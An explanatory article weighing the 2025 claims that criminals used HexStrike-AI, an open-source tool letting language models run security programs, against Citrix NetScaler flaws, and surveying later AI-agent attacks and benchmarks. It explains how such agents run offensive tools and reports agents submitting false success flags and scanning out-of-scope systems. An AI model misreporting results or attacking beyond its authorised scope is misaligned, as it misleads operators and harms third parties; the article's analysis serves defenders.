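# HexStrike-AI and the Citrix NetScaler flaws: the 2025 forum claims of AI-aided exploitation

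## The Citrix flaws and the HexStrike-AI tool

HexStrike-AI is an open-source program that lets a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, operate the tools security testers use to find and attack weaknesses in computer systems. On 2 September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing the use of HexStrike-AI against three vulnerabilities in Citrix NetScaler, a line of network appliances. Citrix had disclosed the vulnerabilities and released fixes a week earlier. One forum poster claimed to have attacked NetScaler appliances successfully with the tool. Check Point took the episode as a sign that AI would soon shorten the time companies have to install a fix.

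### NetScaler and its three vulnerabilities

The name NetScaler covers two products. NetScaler ADC (application delivery controller) spreads incoming traffic over a company's servers, and NetScaler Gateway lets staff log in from outside and reach internal applications and desktops. Both sit at the edge of the company's network, so they have to accept connections from the internet before verifying who is making them. An attacker who takes over either one is already past the outer defences and in a position that logins and internal traffic pass through.

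The Stack reported that ransomware gangs had broken into Boeing and the Chinese bank ICBC through Citrix Bleed, a 2023 NetScaler flaw, and that ransomware groups had also targeted a similar flaw, Citrix Bleed 2, in the summer of 2025.

Citrix's *NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway Security Bulletin* lists the three vulnerabilities disclosed on 26 August 2025. A CVE number publicly identifies a known software vulnerability. The severity scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10.

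| Vulnerability | Flaw and possible effect | Severity | What an attacker needs | Attacks known at disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-7775 | Memory overflow: remote code execution or a crash | 9.2 | An appliance set up for remote access or login, or for certain kinds of traffic handling | Yes |
| CVE-2025-7776 | Memory overflow: erratic behaviour and a crash | 8.8 | An appliance set up for remote access with a PCoIP profile | None reported |
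| CVE-2025-8424 | Faulty access control on the management interface | 8.7 | Access to one of the appliance's management addresses | None reported |

In a memory overflow, a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. This often crashes the program, but an attacker can sometimes craft input that makes it run the attacker's code instead. Doing this over a network is called remote code execution, and CVE-2025-7775 allows it without a login.

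The flaw is hard to use, however. Citrix rated the attack complexity as high, and *CVE-2025-7775*, an analysis by the security company Rapid7, attributes the rating to the nature of memory corruption, since memory layout differs from one system to the next and attempts tend to fail. When Rapid7 wrote the analysis, it knew of no public exploit (code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability), but it expected broad attacks once one appeared.

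An appliance is vulnerable to CVE-2025-7775 if it is configured in any one of several ways. The most important is as a gateway for remote access or as a login server. Appliances are also vulnerable if they balance web traffic to servers with IPv6 addresses (the newer form of internet address) or redirect traffic for HDX, Citrix's remote-desktop technology. Rapid7 pointed out that the gateway or login server condition also applied to Citrix Bleed and Citrix Bleed 2, which attackers still exploited widely.

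CVE-2025-7776 affects only appliances set up as a gateway with a profile for PCoIP, a protocol that transmits the image of a remote desktop. Its main effect is to put the appliance out of service. CVE-2025-8424 could do more damage, but Citrix scored it as exploitable only from an adjacent network, and a company that blocks outside access to its management addresses has already removed most of the risk. Citrix offered no workaround for any of the three flaws. Customers who ran their own appliances had to install the new version, while Citrix updated the cloud services it manages.

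The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, and federal agencies must deal with each entry by a set date. CISA added CVE-2025-7775 on the day it was disclosed. By The Stack's count, it was the fifth Citrix flaw added that year. Agencies had two days, until 28 August, to deal with it, according to the copy of the entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

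### Zero-day and n-day

A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before a fix is available. An n-day, which may earlier have been a zero-day, is one that the maker has disclosed and fixed but that remains open on every system whose owner has not installed the fix.

CVE-2025-7775 went through both stages. Citrix acknowledged in its bulletin that it knew of attacks on unprotected appliances. Since the fixes came out with the bulletin, Rapid7 concluded that somebody had used the flaw as a zero-day, but did not know who. Citrix reported no attacks on the other two flaws, CVE-2025-7776 and CVE-2025-8424. Some may still have occurred, but there is no basis for calling those flaws zero-days. SC Media correctly counted only one zero-day in its headline, *Citrix patches critical zero-day, two other flaws*. Check Point wrongly wrote that Citrix had disclosed "three zero-day vulnerabilities",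 even though it marked attacks on the other two as unconfirmed in the list directly below.

Whether a flaw is a zero-day or an n-day matters for judging what an AI tool might have contributed. Somebody must discover a zero-day before the maker has fixed it, whereas an attacker using an n-day can start from the published description and compare the repaired software with the old version. All three flaws were n-days for anyone who started work after 26 August.

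Toulas (2025) used the more accurate term, "n-day", in *Hackers use new HexStrike-AI tool to rapidly exploit n-day flaws*. He also reported that the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found nearly 8,000 still vulnerable to CVE-2025-7775 on 2 September, down from 28,000 the week before.

N-days can stay useful to attackers for much longer than a week. Citrix fixed another NetScaler memory overflow, CVE-2026-8452, on 30 June 2026, and eight weeks later, on 26 August, CISA announced that attackers were exploiting it, according to Help Net Security's *Previously patched Citrix NetScaler flaw exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-8452)* (2026).

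### How HexStrike-AI works

A language model on its own produces only text, so it needs a way to call other programs before it can act on a computer. HexStrike-AI provides this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. It gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it needs. The model writes a request to call a function, and the server runs it and returns the result as text. A model that repeatedly chooses actions and reads their results is called an agent.

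joshuaberkowitz.us' *HexStrike AI*, a walkthrough from August 2025, describes two main parts of the code. One file contains the functions available to the model, most of which are thin wrappers, each for one existing security program. The other file is a separate server, normally on the user's own machine, which starts those programs, monitors them and collects their output.

Suppose a user wants to know which network services her laptop is offering to other machines. She asks Claude in a chat program that she has connected to HexStrike-AI. Claude picks the function "nmap_scan" from the list and fills in the laptop's address and the type of scan. The function passes these to the server, which assembles the command for Nmap, a free, long-established program that checks which of a machine's network ports respond. Nmap then runs as it would if she had started it by hand.

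The server returns structured output, and Claude reads it. The scan may have found an open file-sharing service and a test web server she had forgotten about. Claude can report this and stop, or call a second function to find the web server's version. If the scan stalls, the retry logic runs it again, and Claude can also switch to a different scanner.

An attack on someone else's system would follow the same loop, but with different functions and without the owner's consent. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* quotes the project's description of "a continuous cycle of prompts, analysis, execution, and feedback", with a human in the loop and external language models. Elsewhere the project advertises agents that run the tools autonomously. How much the human decides probably depends on the chat program, since many ask the user to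 approve each call and some let the user turn this off.

The model interprets the goal, chooses the function, fills in the inputs and interprets the results. The server builds commands, runs them, handles time limits and retries, stores earlier results and formats the output. The older programs that the server runs contain the methods for scanning a port or testing a password.

Muhammad Osama, who created HexStrike-AI, rejected the description of it as a mere wrapper in iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, and said that it analyses targets and adapts its strategy automatically. The server has a "decision engine" that selects tools and settings. But the components in the walkthrough are ordinary ones for running a web service and managing processes, and none is a language model. This suggests that the engine follows fixed rules and that the open-ended reasoning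 comes from the external model.

Check Point's account of one function, "execute_command", blurs this boundary. The company presented it as the place where HexStrike-AI turns intent into action. In its account, the agent supplies a command string and the framework determines how to execute it. The documentation describes something much simpler. According to the project's README, copied on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the corresponding entry point executes "arbitrary commands with caching". PolicyLayer's *Hexstrike Ai MCP server*, a registry record of the functions, likewise describes it as executing an arbitrary command, with logging.

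A security flaw in HexStrike-AI itself also suggests that the server runs commands without interpreting what the user meant. AHA!, a group of security researchers, showed in *CVE-2025-35028* (2025) that the part of the server that executes commands would also run extra commands hidden in the inputs to a scan. The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2025-35028 Detail*, confirms that the server made no attempt to clean up such inputs in its default configuration. The function runs the string it receives, after the model has already translated a request such as "find out what is open" into a precise command.

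Reports about the tool also gave higher agent counts than its README. The README lists more than 150 security tools and "12+" AI agents, and names twelve agents. Check Point's report opened with "more than 150 specialized AI agents" but later used the same figure for tools. The Hacker News (2025) reported dozens of agents.

Even the smaller count of twelve agents looks high if an agent is a language model that chooses its own actions. Several of the twelve, including "PerformanceMonitor", "RateLimitDetector" and "GracefulDegradation", have the names and stated duties of ordinary program modules. PolicyLayer's record of the tools lists 150 callable functions, but about twenty do housekeeping, such as clearing stored results or listing files, and some programs appear twice, in a basic and an advanced version. One function is named "generate_exploit_from_cve", but only tests can show how well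 it generates exploits.

### Author, terms of use and dates

Osama describes himself on GitHub, where he published the code, as a security researcher and red-team specialist. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. He has also organised capture-the-flag contests, in which participants break into systems built for the purpose. By August 2026 he was leading work on an autonomous testing platform at the company Lyrie.ai.

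According to The Hacker News, the project's website offers HexStrike-AI for authorised red-team work, such contests and bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. The README permits these uses, as well as research on systems the user owns or has permission to test. It forbids unauthorised testing, data theft and other malicious activity, and advises users to run the program in an isolated environment and monitor the agents.

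These terms depend on the user's good faith. The server requires no login by default, and the function that restricts web requests to an agreed target lets the user set that target. HexStrike-AI is therefore a dual-use tool, as useful to criminals as to authorised testers. Osama accepted a comparison with Metasploit, an older collection of ready-made exploits that both groups have used for years. After Check Point's report, the project replied on LinkedIn that it had built the framework for defenders and researchers, "not to fuel malicious activity", as quoted in SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025).

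Osama created the repository on 10 July 2025. SC Media dated the release of version 6.0, which Check Point examined, to about two weeks before the report. The release may have been slightly earlier, because the README copy Ecosyste.ms recorded on 14 August already describes version 6.0. The project does not tag its releases, so no exact date exists.

Either way, Check Point's summary cannot be right as it stands. It says criminals turned to the tool against the Citrix flaws "within hours of its release", but the repository was more than six weeks old when Citrix disclosed those flaws on 26 August. In the body of the report, Check Point refers instead to the twelve hours after the disclosure, which fits the dates.

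HexStrike-AI was still obscure on 14 August, when it had 76 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Just after the report, Daily Security Review counted more than 1,800 stars and over 400 forks, or copies of the code made by other users. Without a count from the days in between, it is unclear how much of that rise came before 2 September.

The project kept gaining stars after the publicity. It had about 5,000 by the end of November 2025, 6,161 in Ecosyste.ms' January 2026 record and 10,900 by August 2026. Stars reflect attention rather than use, and they don't show whether the interest comes from security testers or criminals.

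## What Check Point found on criminal forums

Amit Weigman, a security and AI specialist at Check Point, wrote the report that connected HexStrike-AI with the Citrix flaws. He included three screenshots from the forums, showing posts about the tool, a Russian-language post claiming successful exploitation, and a list of "seemingly vulnerable" NetScaler machines. He also said, in one sentence, that people were offering such machines for sale. He named no victim and described no working exploit or trace of HexStrike-AI on a compromised appliance. Check Point's *Partner POV HexStrike AI When LLMs Meet Zero Day Exploitation*, a copy of the report on a partner company's website, contains the same evidence, as does the press release that Check Point (2025) issued a day later.

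### The posts, the list and the sale

According to their caption, the posts about the tool date from "shortly after its release", but the caption does not mention Citrix. Weigman was more specific in the text, writing that during the twelve hours after Citrix's disclosure, Check Point saw people on underground forums discussing how to use HexStrike-AI to find and exploit vulnerable NetScaler appliances. This is good evidence of interest, since the tool was still obscure in mid-August, yet people on criminal forums already knew of it and thought of NetScaler within half a day. But people can discuss an attack without attempting it, and Weigman did not report how many people took part, on which forums, or whether any of them had installed the program.

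The post claiming success is the only evidence shown that directly concerns an attack. Weigman showed the Russian original above a Google Translate version in English, so readers of Russian can check the translation. This is useful because Russian verbs often show whether an action was completed, and machine translation can lose that distinction.

Even a perfect translation would show only what the poster wrote. People on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate, since a reputation for skill attracts buyers and partners, and nobody can check a boast about an unnamed target. To verify the claims, an investigator would need evidence such as logs from a compromised appliance, a record of the tool's session, or the exploit itself. Check Point could also have tested HexStrike-AI on its own NetScaler appliance. Weigman described his team's analysis of the source code but reported no such test.

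Check Point does not seem to have treated the post as proof either. According to the caption, the poster claimed to have exploited "the latest Citrix CVE's". The plural would have to include at least one of CVE-2025-7776, which mainly crashes an appliance, and CVE-2025-8424, which requires access to a management address. Yet Weigman listed attacks on both as unconfirmed in the same report.

The list of machines is limited evidence of an attack, because scanning alone could have produced it. In the caption, Weigman called the machines "seemingly vulnerable" and said HexStrike-AI had "curated" them. In the text, he dropped "seemingly" and said people had been able to scan vulnerable machines with the tool. A scanner sends requests to a machine and reads the replies, which often reveal the product and sometimes its version. Anyone can then compare that version with the ones Citrix has fixed.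 The Shadowserver Foundation also counted vulnerable appliances by scanning, without breaking into any.

Such a list can also include machines that are not vulnerable, because CVE-2025-7775 affects only appliances with certain configurations, and a version number does not show how an appliance is configured. HexStrike-AI could have produced the list, since running scanners and collecting their output is the simplest thing it does, but a person could also have produced it by running the same scanners by hand.

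Weigman wrote that the machines "are now being offered for sale". This could mean that someone was selling a list of addresses worth attacking, or access to machines already broken into. Weigman was writing about machines that people had scanned, which suggests a list, and he mentioned no price, buyer or proof of access. If the seller did have access, someone must have broken into the machines, but that would not show whether HexStrike-AI had played any part.

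### Hours, minutes and webshells

Weigman opened the report with a summary of key findings, and three of its claims are stronger than the text below them.

Weigman wrote there that criminals had turned to HexStrike-AI "within hours of its release", but he can only have meant within hours of Citrix's disclosure. That makes the claim less dramatic, because people could already have had the tool for weeks when a promising flaw appeared and they considered using it. The twelve-hour figure also applies only to the discussion. He gave no date for the post claiming success, which could have appeared at any time in the week before his report.

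The ten-minute figure appears twice, with different meanings. In the summary, it is the time criminals claim to need to exploit the flaws, down from days. Later, Weigman wrote in his own voice that a task which might take a person days or weeks "can now be initiated in under 10 minutes", which refers to starting the task, not finishing it. He described no timed run with a known target and a result, so the claim that anyone completed an attack in under ten minutes comes only from people on the forums.

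The summary is most misleading about webshells. A webshell is a small program that an attacker leaves on a compromised server to send it commands later. Weigman wrote that criminals were attempting to use HexStrike-AI against the flaws, "with attackers dropping webshells for unauthenticated remote code execution". Most readers will assume that the people using HexStrike-AI left the webshells. But in the body of the report, Weigman mentioned webshells only as a result of attacks on CVE-2025-7775 that were already under way and as something defenders should look for, without connecting them to the tool.

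Attackers did use the Citrix flaws to leave webshells, and SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, also warned of these and other backdoors. But no published evidence links HexStrike-AI to any of them or to whoever first used CVE-2025-7775 as a zero-day.

### Caution and alarm in the report

Weigman was more careful in places than many who repeated him. He wrote that the barrier to exploiting such flaws "seems to have collapsed", that criminals "claim" to save time, and that the machines were "seemingly" vulnerable. His team also read the program's source code and explained how it makes security tools available to a language model. Their explanation is broadly right, apart from the confusion over agents and the command function.

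Even unconfirmed forum talk about plans to use a new tool against a new flaw can warn defenders that attacks may soon come from many people who can't write an exploit themselves. Weigman recommended monitoring such discussions for this reason. Here the warning added little urgency, because Citrix had already reported attacks and the deadline for US federal agencies to deal with CVE-2025-7775 had passed five days earlier. His main advice, to install the fixes immediately, was right whether or not anyone had used HexStrike-AI.

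Weigman did not maintain this caution. He began one sentence by writing that a defensive tool "has been claimed to be rapidly repurposed" for attacks and ended it by calling the tool "a widely available platform driving real-world attacks". In the conclusion he called HexStrike-AI "a watershed moment", described attacks coordinated by AI as "an operational reality", and stated that people were already using the tool against zero-days. The exhibits show only that one person claimed to have done this.

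Check Point sells security products, so it had a commercial interest in the stronger wording. Besides faster patching, Weigman recommended AI-driven defences, adaptive detection and threat intelligence, all of which security companies sell. The copy on the partner's website ends with an invitation to contact an expert.

Check Point also had an interest in showing that its earlier prediction was right. A previous company blog post had described a "brain" that would direct large numbers of specialised AI agents in an attack, and Weigman wrote that HexStrike-AI matched this concept exactly. In the press release, the conclusion appears under the heading "We Told You So?". This is a reason to give the exhibits more weight than the conclusions Check Point drew from them, though it does not make the observations false.

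### How the press retold it

News outlets relied on Check Point for their accounts of the attacks and differed mainly in how they treated the claim of success. The Hacker News was among the more careful, writing that criminals were "attempting" to use the tool and attributing the successes to their own claims. But it wrote that they claimed to have exploited all three flaws, which is more than Check Point's caption supports. iTnews called the posters "alleged threat actors" and noted that nobody had yet independently tested or verified HexStrike-AI, although it opened with Check Point's view that criminals were already using it in attacks.

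Several articles open by reporting attacks but later describe only discussion. SC Media first reported, citing Check Point, that cybercriminals had used HexStrike-AI to exploit the flaws, but the article later said only that they had "discussed using" the tool. Toulas, writing for BleepingComputer, began by saying that hackers were increasingly using it "in real attacks", but he based this on the "significant chatter" that Check Point had observed.

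TechRadar's *New AI-powered HexStrike tool is being used to target multiple Citrix security flaws* contradicts its headline in the body, where the journalist acknowledged that the chatter "isn't evidence enough of abuse" and discussed what would follow "if confirmed". The article also reported that HexStrike-AI had "allegedly" helped criminals gain control of appliances and leave webshells. Check Point's summary suggests this connection, but its text does not state it. TechRadar credited BleepingComputer, whose article was itself a retelling.

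Thailand's official computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, also repeated the claim of success in a headline, *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025).

News coverage also changed the meaning of the ten-minute figure. Weigman thought someone could have "initiated" the task in under ten minutes. SC Media reported the figure as the time in which a tool like HexStrike-AI could develop an exploit, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* said the task could now be "accomplished" in that time.

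PCrisk's *Hexstrike-AI Turns Exploits Into Instant Attacks* went furthest beyond Check Point's findings. PCrisk wrote that security researchers had "quickly confirmed" that the tool cut exploitation time to under ten minutes, but Check Point had not confirmed this. PCrisk also wrote that forum users had described giving Citrix's advisory to HexStrike-AI and watching it scan appliances, generate exploits and install webshells. Check Point's text contains no such description, and PCrisk gave no source for it. PCrisk also quoted a forum comment, "I'm no longer a coder-worker, but an operator," without giving its origin. If genuine, the comment may reflect enthusiasm for the tool, but it does not mention a successful attack.

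Check Point became more cautious within a week. *8th September* (2025), a weekly bulletin from Check Point Research, reports that criminals "quickly tried to repurpose" the tool against "different vulnerabilities". The item on HexStrike-AI mentions neither Citrix nor a successful attack. It repeats the claim that the tool reduces exploitation time from days to minutes, but no longer attributes it to the criminals.

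### The OECD monitor's entry

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news about harm from AI for use in policy discussions. Its entry *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025) classifies this episode as an "AI incident" that resulted in "real-world security breaches". It lists the harms as economic or property damage, damage to reputation, and harm to human or fundamental rights.

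The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines the monitor's two main labels. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

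Language models assign these labels. Software first groups news articles into events. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and if most of an event's articles receive a different label from the event, the event is relabelled to match them. Another model writes the title, summary and details of harm from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify what the articles report. It marks the entry's text as AI-generated and warns readers not to present it as the organisation's official view.

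The entry on HexStrike-AI includes nine articles, and the models labelled all of them as describing an incident. One is a TechRadar article which states that the chatter was not enough evidence. The model's explanation for that article is that use of the tool "has directly caused harm through unauthorized access and persistence". Another is an article from The Register, whose headline has criminals only "boast" of using HexStrike-AI.

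Counting labels across articles can correct a mistake by one journalist or in one classification, but not a mistake that all the articles share. The nine labels amount to far fewer than nine independent confirmations. At least four of the articles, in SC Media, iTnews, TechRadar and Infosecurity Magazine, took their account of the attacks from Check Point. Two others have the same headline, apart from the name of the site, and are probably the same article.

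A later correction would probably not change the entry, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and the model writes the summary when the event first enters the database.

The published evidence supports the label "hazard". HexStrike-AI, a public program, could help people attack a flaw that thousands of appliances still had, and people on criminal forums were discussing using it that way. Harm from HexStrike-AI was plausible, but nobody had shown that it had occurred. Attackers did harm some NetScaler owners through CVE-2025-7775, but the OECD's definition of an AI incident requires an AI system to have contributed to the harm.

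Modest evidence could change this, because the definition includes indirect harm. If a buyer used a list compiled with HexStrike-AI to break into a single appliance, the episode would arguably count as an incident, even if the buyer wrote the exploit without AI. If the Russian-language post is true, the episode was an incident from the start.

### What Check Point reported later

No one appears to have confirmed since then that anyone used HexStrike-AI to break into a NetScaler appliance. Check Point does not appear to have corrected its report, but the company's later publications give some reason to doubt the strongest language of September 2025.

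Check Point's vice-president of research, Lotem Finkelstein, said in a press release on the company's annual report that attackers were moving towards more automation, "with early signs of autonomous techniques emerging" (Check Point, 2026). This description came later than "operational reality" but is much more modest.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reported that forum activity makes up most of the observable evidence of criminals' use of AI, and that it comes mainly from people whose efforts "remain relatively unsophisticated". More capable attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums. This pattern makes it less likely that whoever wrote the Russian-language post had mastered a difficult memory flaw. It also means that a skilled attacker could have used HexStrike-AI against NetScaler without posting about it, so the lack of confirmation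 does not prove that nobody did.

By 26 May 2026 Check Point had stronger evidence from other cases. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) lists several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over several weeks. The company concluded that attacks run by AI had moved from "experimental, state-sponsored use" to use by criminals. If criminals made that move only in the spring of 2026, Weigman was premature in describing it as a reality the previous September. In July Check Point Research wrote in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) that AI had "crossed from assistant to operator", and cited espionage campaigns linked to China and a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies.

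## Tests of HexStrike-AI and later use of such tools by attackers

Few people have published tests of HexStrike-AI, and none seems to have tried it on a NetScaler appliance. In September 2025, iTnews staff connected version 6.0 to Claude and had it use common security tools to collect information about websites. The connection worked, but collecting such information is an early and easy step in an attack, and iTnews did not report trying to exploit a flaw.

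### Hands-on and controlled tests

A year later, Debatty (2026), of the Belgian research group CyLab, gave the tool a more demanding test and had more trouble with it, as he reports in *Experimenting with AI driven pentesting*. He installed HexStrike-AI on Kali, a version of Linux that comes with many security programs, and operated it through a desktop chat program. The documentation listed 127 tools, but only 73 were available on his machine because HexStrike-AI can only run programs that are already installed.

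Some of the calls contained wrong arguments, the inputs that tell a program what to do and to which target. In one case the program failed, but in others it ran, and Debatty ended up scanning something "completely out of scope". Some tools timed out, and the chat program stopped responding on any web application larger than a toy example. He judged HexStrike-AI too unreliable for professional use.

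The stray scan of a stranger's system is the most serious of these faults for authorised testers because it may break a contract or the law, but criminals have much less reason to care.

An informal trial like this shows that the tool can fail in several ways in ordinary use, but not how often it fails or which component was to blame. Debatty blamed HexStrike-AI for the wrong arguments, but the connected model fills in many of the inputs, and he does not name the model. The chat program that hung was a separate product.

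Age may also have played a part. The last change to the code dated from 20 September 2025, less than three weeks after Check Point's report, and users' problem reports had piled up without an answer. Security programs change their options over time, so a wrapper that nobody maintains will start to issue outdated commands. Osama had told iTnews that he was working on version 7.0, with more tools and a system for looking up reference material, but a year later it had evidently not reached the public repository. HexStrike-AI may therefore have worked better when the forum users discussed it than when Debatty tried it. (He dates the Citrix episode to August 2026, a slip for 2025.)

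A controlled test from the autumn of 2025 gave a better result. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025) measured how often Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, completed test attacks with and without HexStrike-AI. Adding HexStrike-AI raised the success rate by 53.85 per cent on a single attempt and by 38.46 per cent with five attempts. The second increase was perhaps smaller because Cursor alone already solved more of the tasks when it could retry. The paper concluded that such tools lower the barrier to serious attacks. The results show that HexStrike-AI can make a capable agent more successful, but the study did not test whether an unskilled person could direct that agent against a real company.

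### How much depends on the model

The same toolkit can succeed or fail depending on the model using it. *PentestMCP* (2025) describes a toolkit that links models to security programs much as HexStrike-AI does. Its developers tested four models with the same tools on a well-known Windows flaw from 2017. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the flaw and exploited it. Grok 4 identified it but did not find a suitable exploit. GPT-4o mistook it for a different flaw and chose the wrong exploit.

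*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of such systems. It mentions HexStrike-AI only as a way of connecting tools and does not test it, but it does test CyberStrikeAI, a similar open-source program that attackers later used widely.

The team compared 13 open-source hacking frameworks with two ordinary programming agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, which had only short instructions and a set of tools. All of them used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, except in tests where the team swapped it for another. Each system attempted 22 web-hacking challenges twice. A success earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130. More than 15 people then spent four months reading the logs.

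The best framework scored 88, and the two plain programming agents scored 72 and 69. CyberStrikeAI scored 55 with 30 tools and only 58 with 115. In one challenge, the version with 115 tools never called the one made for the task and spent most of its turns on general-purpose commands. The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do, though press reports emphasized HexStrike-AI's 150.

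One challenge is directly relevant to the Citrix claims because it involved a publicly known flaw, in the Apache web server. The agent named the correct CVE in 25 of 30 runs but exploited the flaw in only eight. The one framework that succeeded both times had a working exploit for it in its reference notes, and failed once the team removed those notes. The NetScaler overflow was harder to exploit than the Apache flaw, and Rapid7 knew of no public exploit for it when it wrote its analysis. Anyone who used HexStrike-AI against NetScaler in August 2025 would have had to move from identifying the flaw to exploiting it, the step at which most of these agents failed, and would have had to do so with an older model.

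Agents also reported successes that had not happened. To prove a break-in, an agent had to submit a "flag", a secret string hidden in the target. Peng and colleagues wrote that eight of the 13 frameworks submitted a false flag at least once, although their breakdown lists only six. CyberStrikeAI did so in three challenges. In one, several agents decoded a string on the target's homepage that read "I'm a Script Kiddie", slang for an unskilled hacker, and submitted it as the flag. Stronger models made similar mistakes. The person who wrote the Russian-language forum post about NetScaler could therefore have sincerely believed an agent's false report of success.

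These scores will soon be out of date, since the model can improve while the framework stays the same. CyberStrikeAI failed both times at a challenge that required combining several flaws when it used DeepSeek, but succeeded both times with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have come out since. Better models can also improve the results of an abandoned program such as HexStrike-AI, as long as its commands still work.

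### APT31 and HexStrike-AI

Google appears to have found the only publicly known case of an identified attacker adopting HexStrike-AI. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February by Google Threat Intelligence Group, covers the misuse of Google's Gemini models in late 2025. APT31, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, used Gemini to analyse vulnerabilities and the results of tests against specific targets in the United States, and to plan further testing. In one prompt, the group claimed to be a security researcher trying out "the hexstrike MCP tooling".

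Google saw the prompts because APT31 sent them to Google's own model. Google did not report seeing HexStrike-AI run, and it named no American organisation that APT31 had broken into as a result. APT31 mentioned the tool while posing as a researcher, a cover story that Google considers invented. The group probably did have the tool, since it wanted help with test results of the kind HexStrike-AI produces. This evidence supports Google's wording, that APT31 was trialling the tool, but not a stronger claim.

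Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with the activity, and used what it had learned to make Gemini and the classifiers that screen requests better at refusing such help. Overall, it judged that no state-backed group had yet gained "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. The prompts are much better evidence than a boast on a forum, though Google has a commercial interest in showing that it has misuse of Gemini under control.

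### CyberStrikeAI in real attacks

There is far more evidence on CyberStrikeAI. Its makers also intended it for authorised testing, and its README told users to test only systems they owned or had permission to attack. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) describes it as combining planning, execution, human oversight and record-keeping in one workspace, whereas HexStrike-AI has to be connected to a separate chat or programming tool.

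The first large campaign connected with CyberStrikeAI hit FortiGate firewalls, which sit at the edge of a network as NetScaler appliances do. Amazon found that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used generative AI to break into more than 600 of them in 55 countries within five weeks, according to TechBriefly's *AI lowering barriers for large scale cyberattacks, Microsoft says* (2026). *AI cyberattacks in 2026*, published by the network security vendor ExtraHop, says that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, running on Claude and DeepSeek, and that it attacked "without human intervention". Amazon made the more modest claim that AI had let one person work at a scale that used to require a larger and more capable team.

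In October 2026 someone used CyberStrikeAI mainly against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI found the attacker's server open to the internet and examined its files. The platform had divided the work among 44 agents, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data and the final report. It had quickly run checks on at least 19 organisations, 16 of them Japanese, and written a report on each in the same format. TrendAI called this "validation activity", meaning attempts to confirm suspected weaknesses, so the 19 organisations were not necessarily broken into.

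TrendAI compared this server with two others whose owners had relied less on AI. On one, a person had led the attack and used a language model for planning and writing tools. The other belonged to an experienced operator who had used AI only to develop tools and scripts. This operator had targeted Citrix, Cisco, F5 and Yamaha devices through published vulnerabilities, management functions and stored passwords. This is the only documented case here that involves Citrix. TrendAI concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

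Microsoft investigated an AI-assisted break-in at an unnamed internet provider. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attacker was querying subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, and had placed webshells on three more servers within 13 minutes. The attacker worked on several tasks at once and, when a login or connection failed, tried again with a different account, tool or route.

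Those 13 minutes measure something different from the ten-minute figure in Check Point's report. The attacker was spreading from a server they already controlled, using techniques that Microsoft called largely familiar, rather than developing an exploit for a new flaw. Microsoft tied the operation to CyberStrikeAI because the compromised machines communicated with an address that hosted the program's console. It cautioned that this connection does not show how the person and the AI divided the work.

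Speed alone is weak evidence of AI. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a 16-day intrusion into four Amazon cloud accounts that included a burst of 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. A language model could not have read each reply and chosen the next request that quickly, so an ordinary script must have sent the requests, though a model may have written or started the script.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported in November that attackers had used CyberStrikeAI against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America and then taken over entire Windows domains. That month the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned of automated attacks with ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and several other agent tools. The Hacker News did not name HexStrike-AI among them. By 2 December, Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) described ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI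 as key tools for attackers.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. AI carried out attack work itself in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025, and in 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. The dataset counts published reports, so some of the rise may reflect greater interest among security companies. It grades cases that rest on an attacker's own claim as "suspected", the weakest of its three grades, and the NetScaler forum post would fall into that group.

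### ThreatBook's withdrawal

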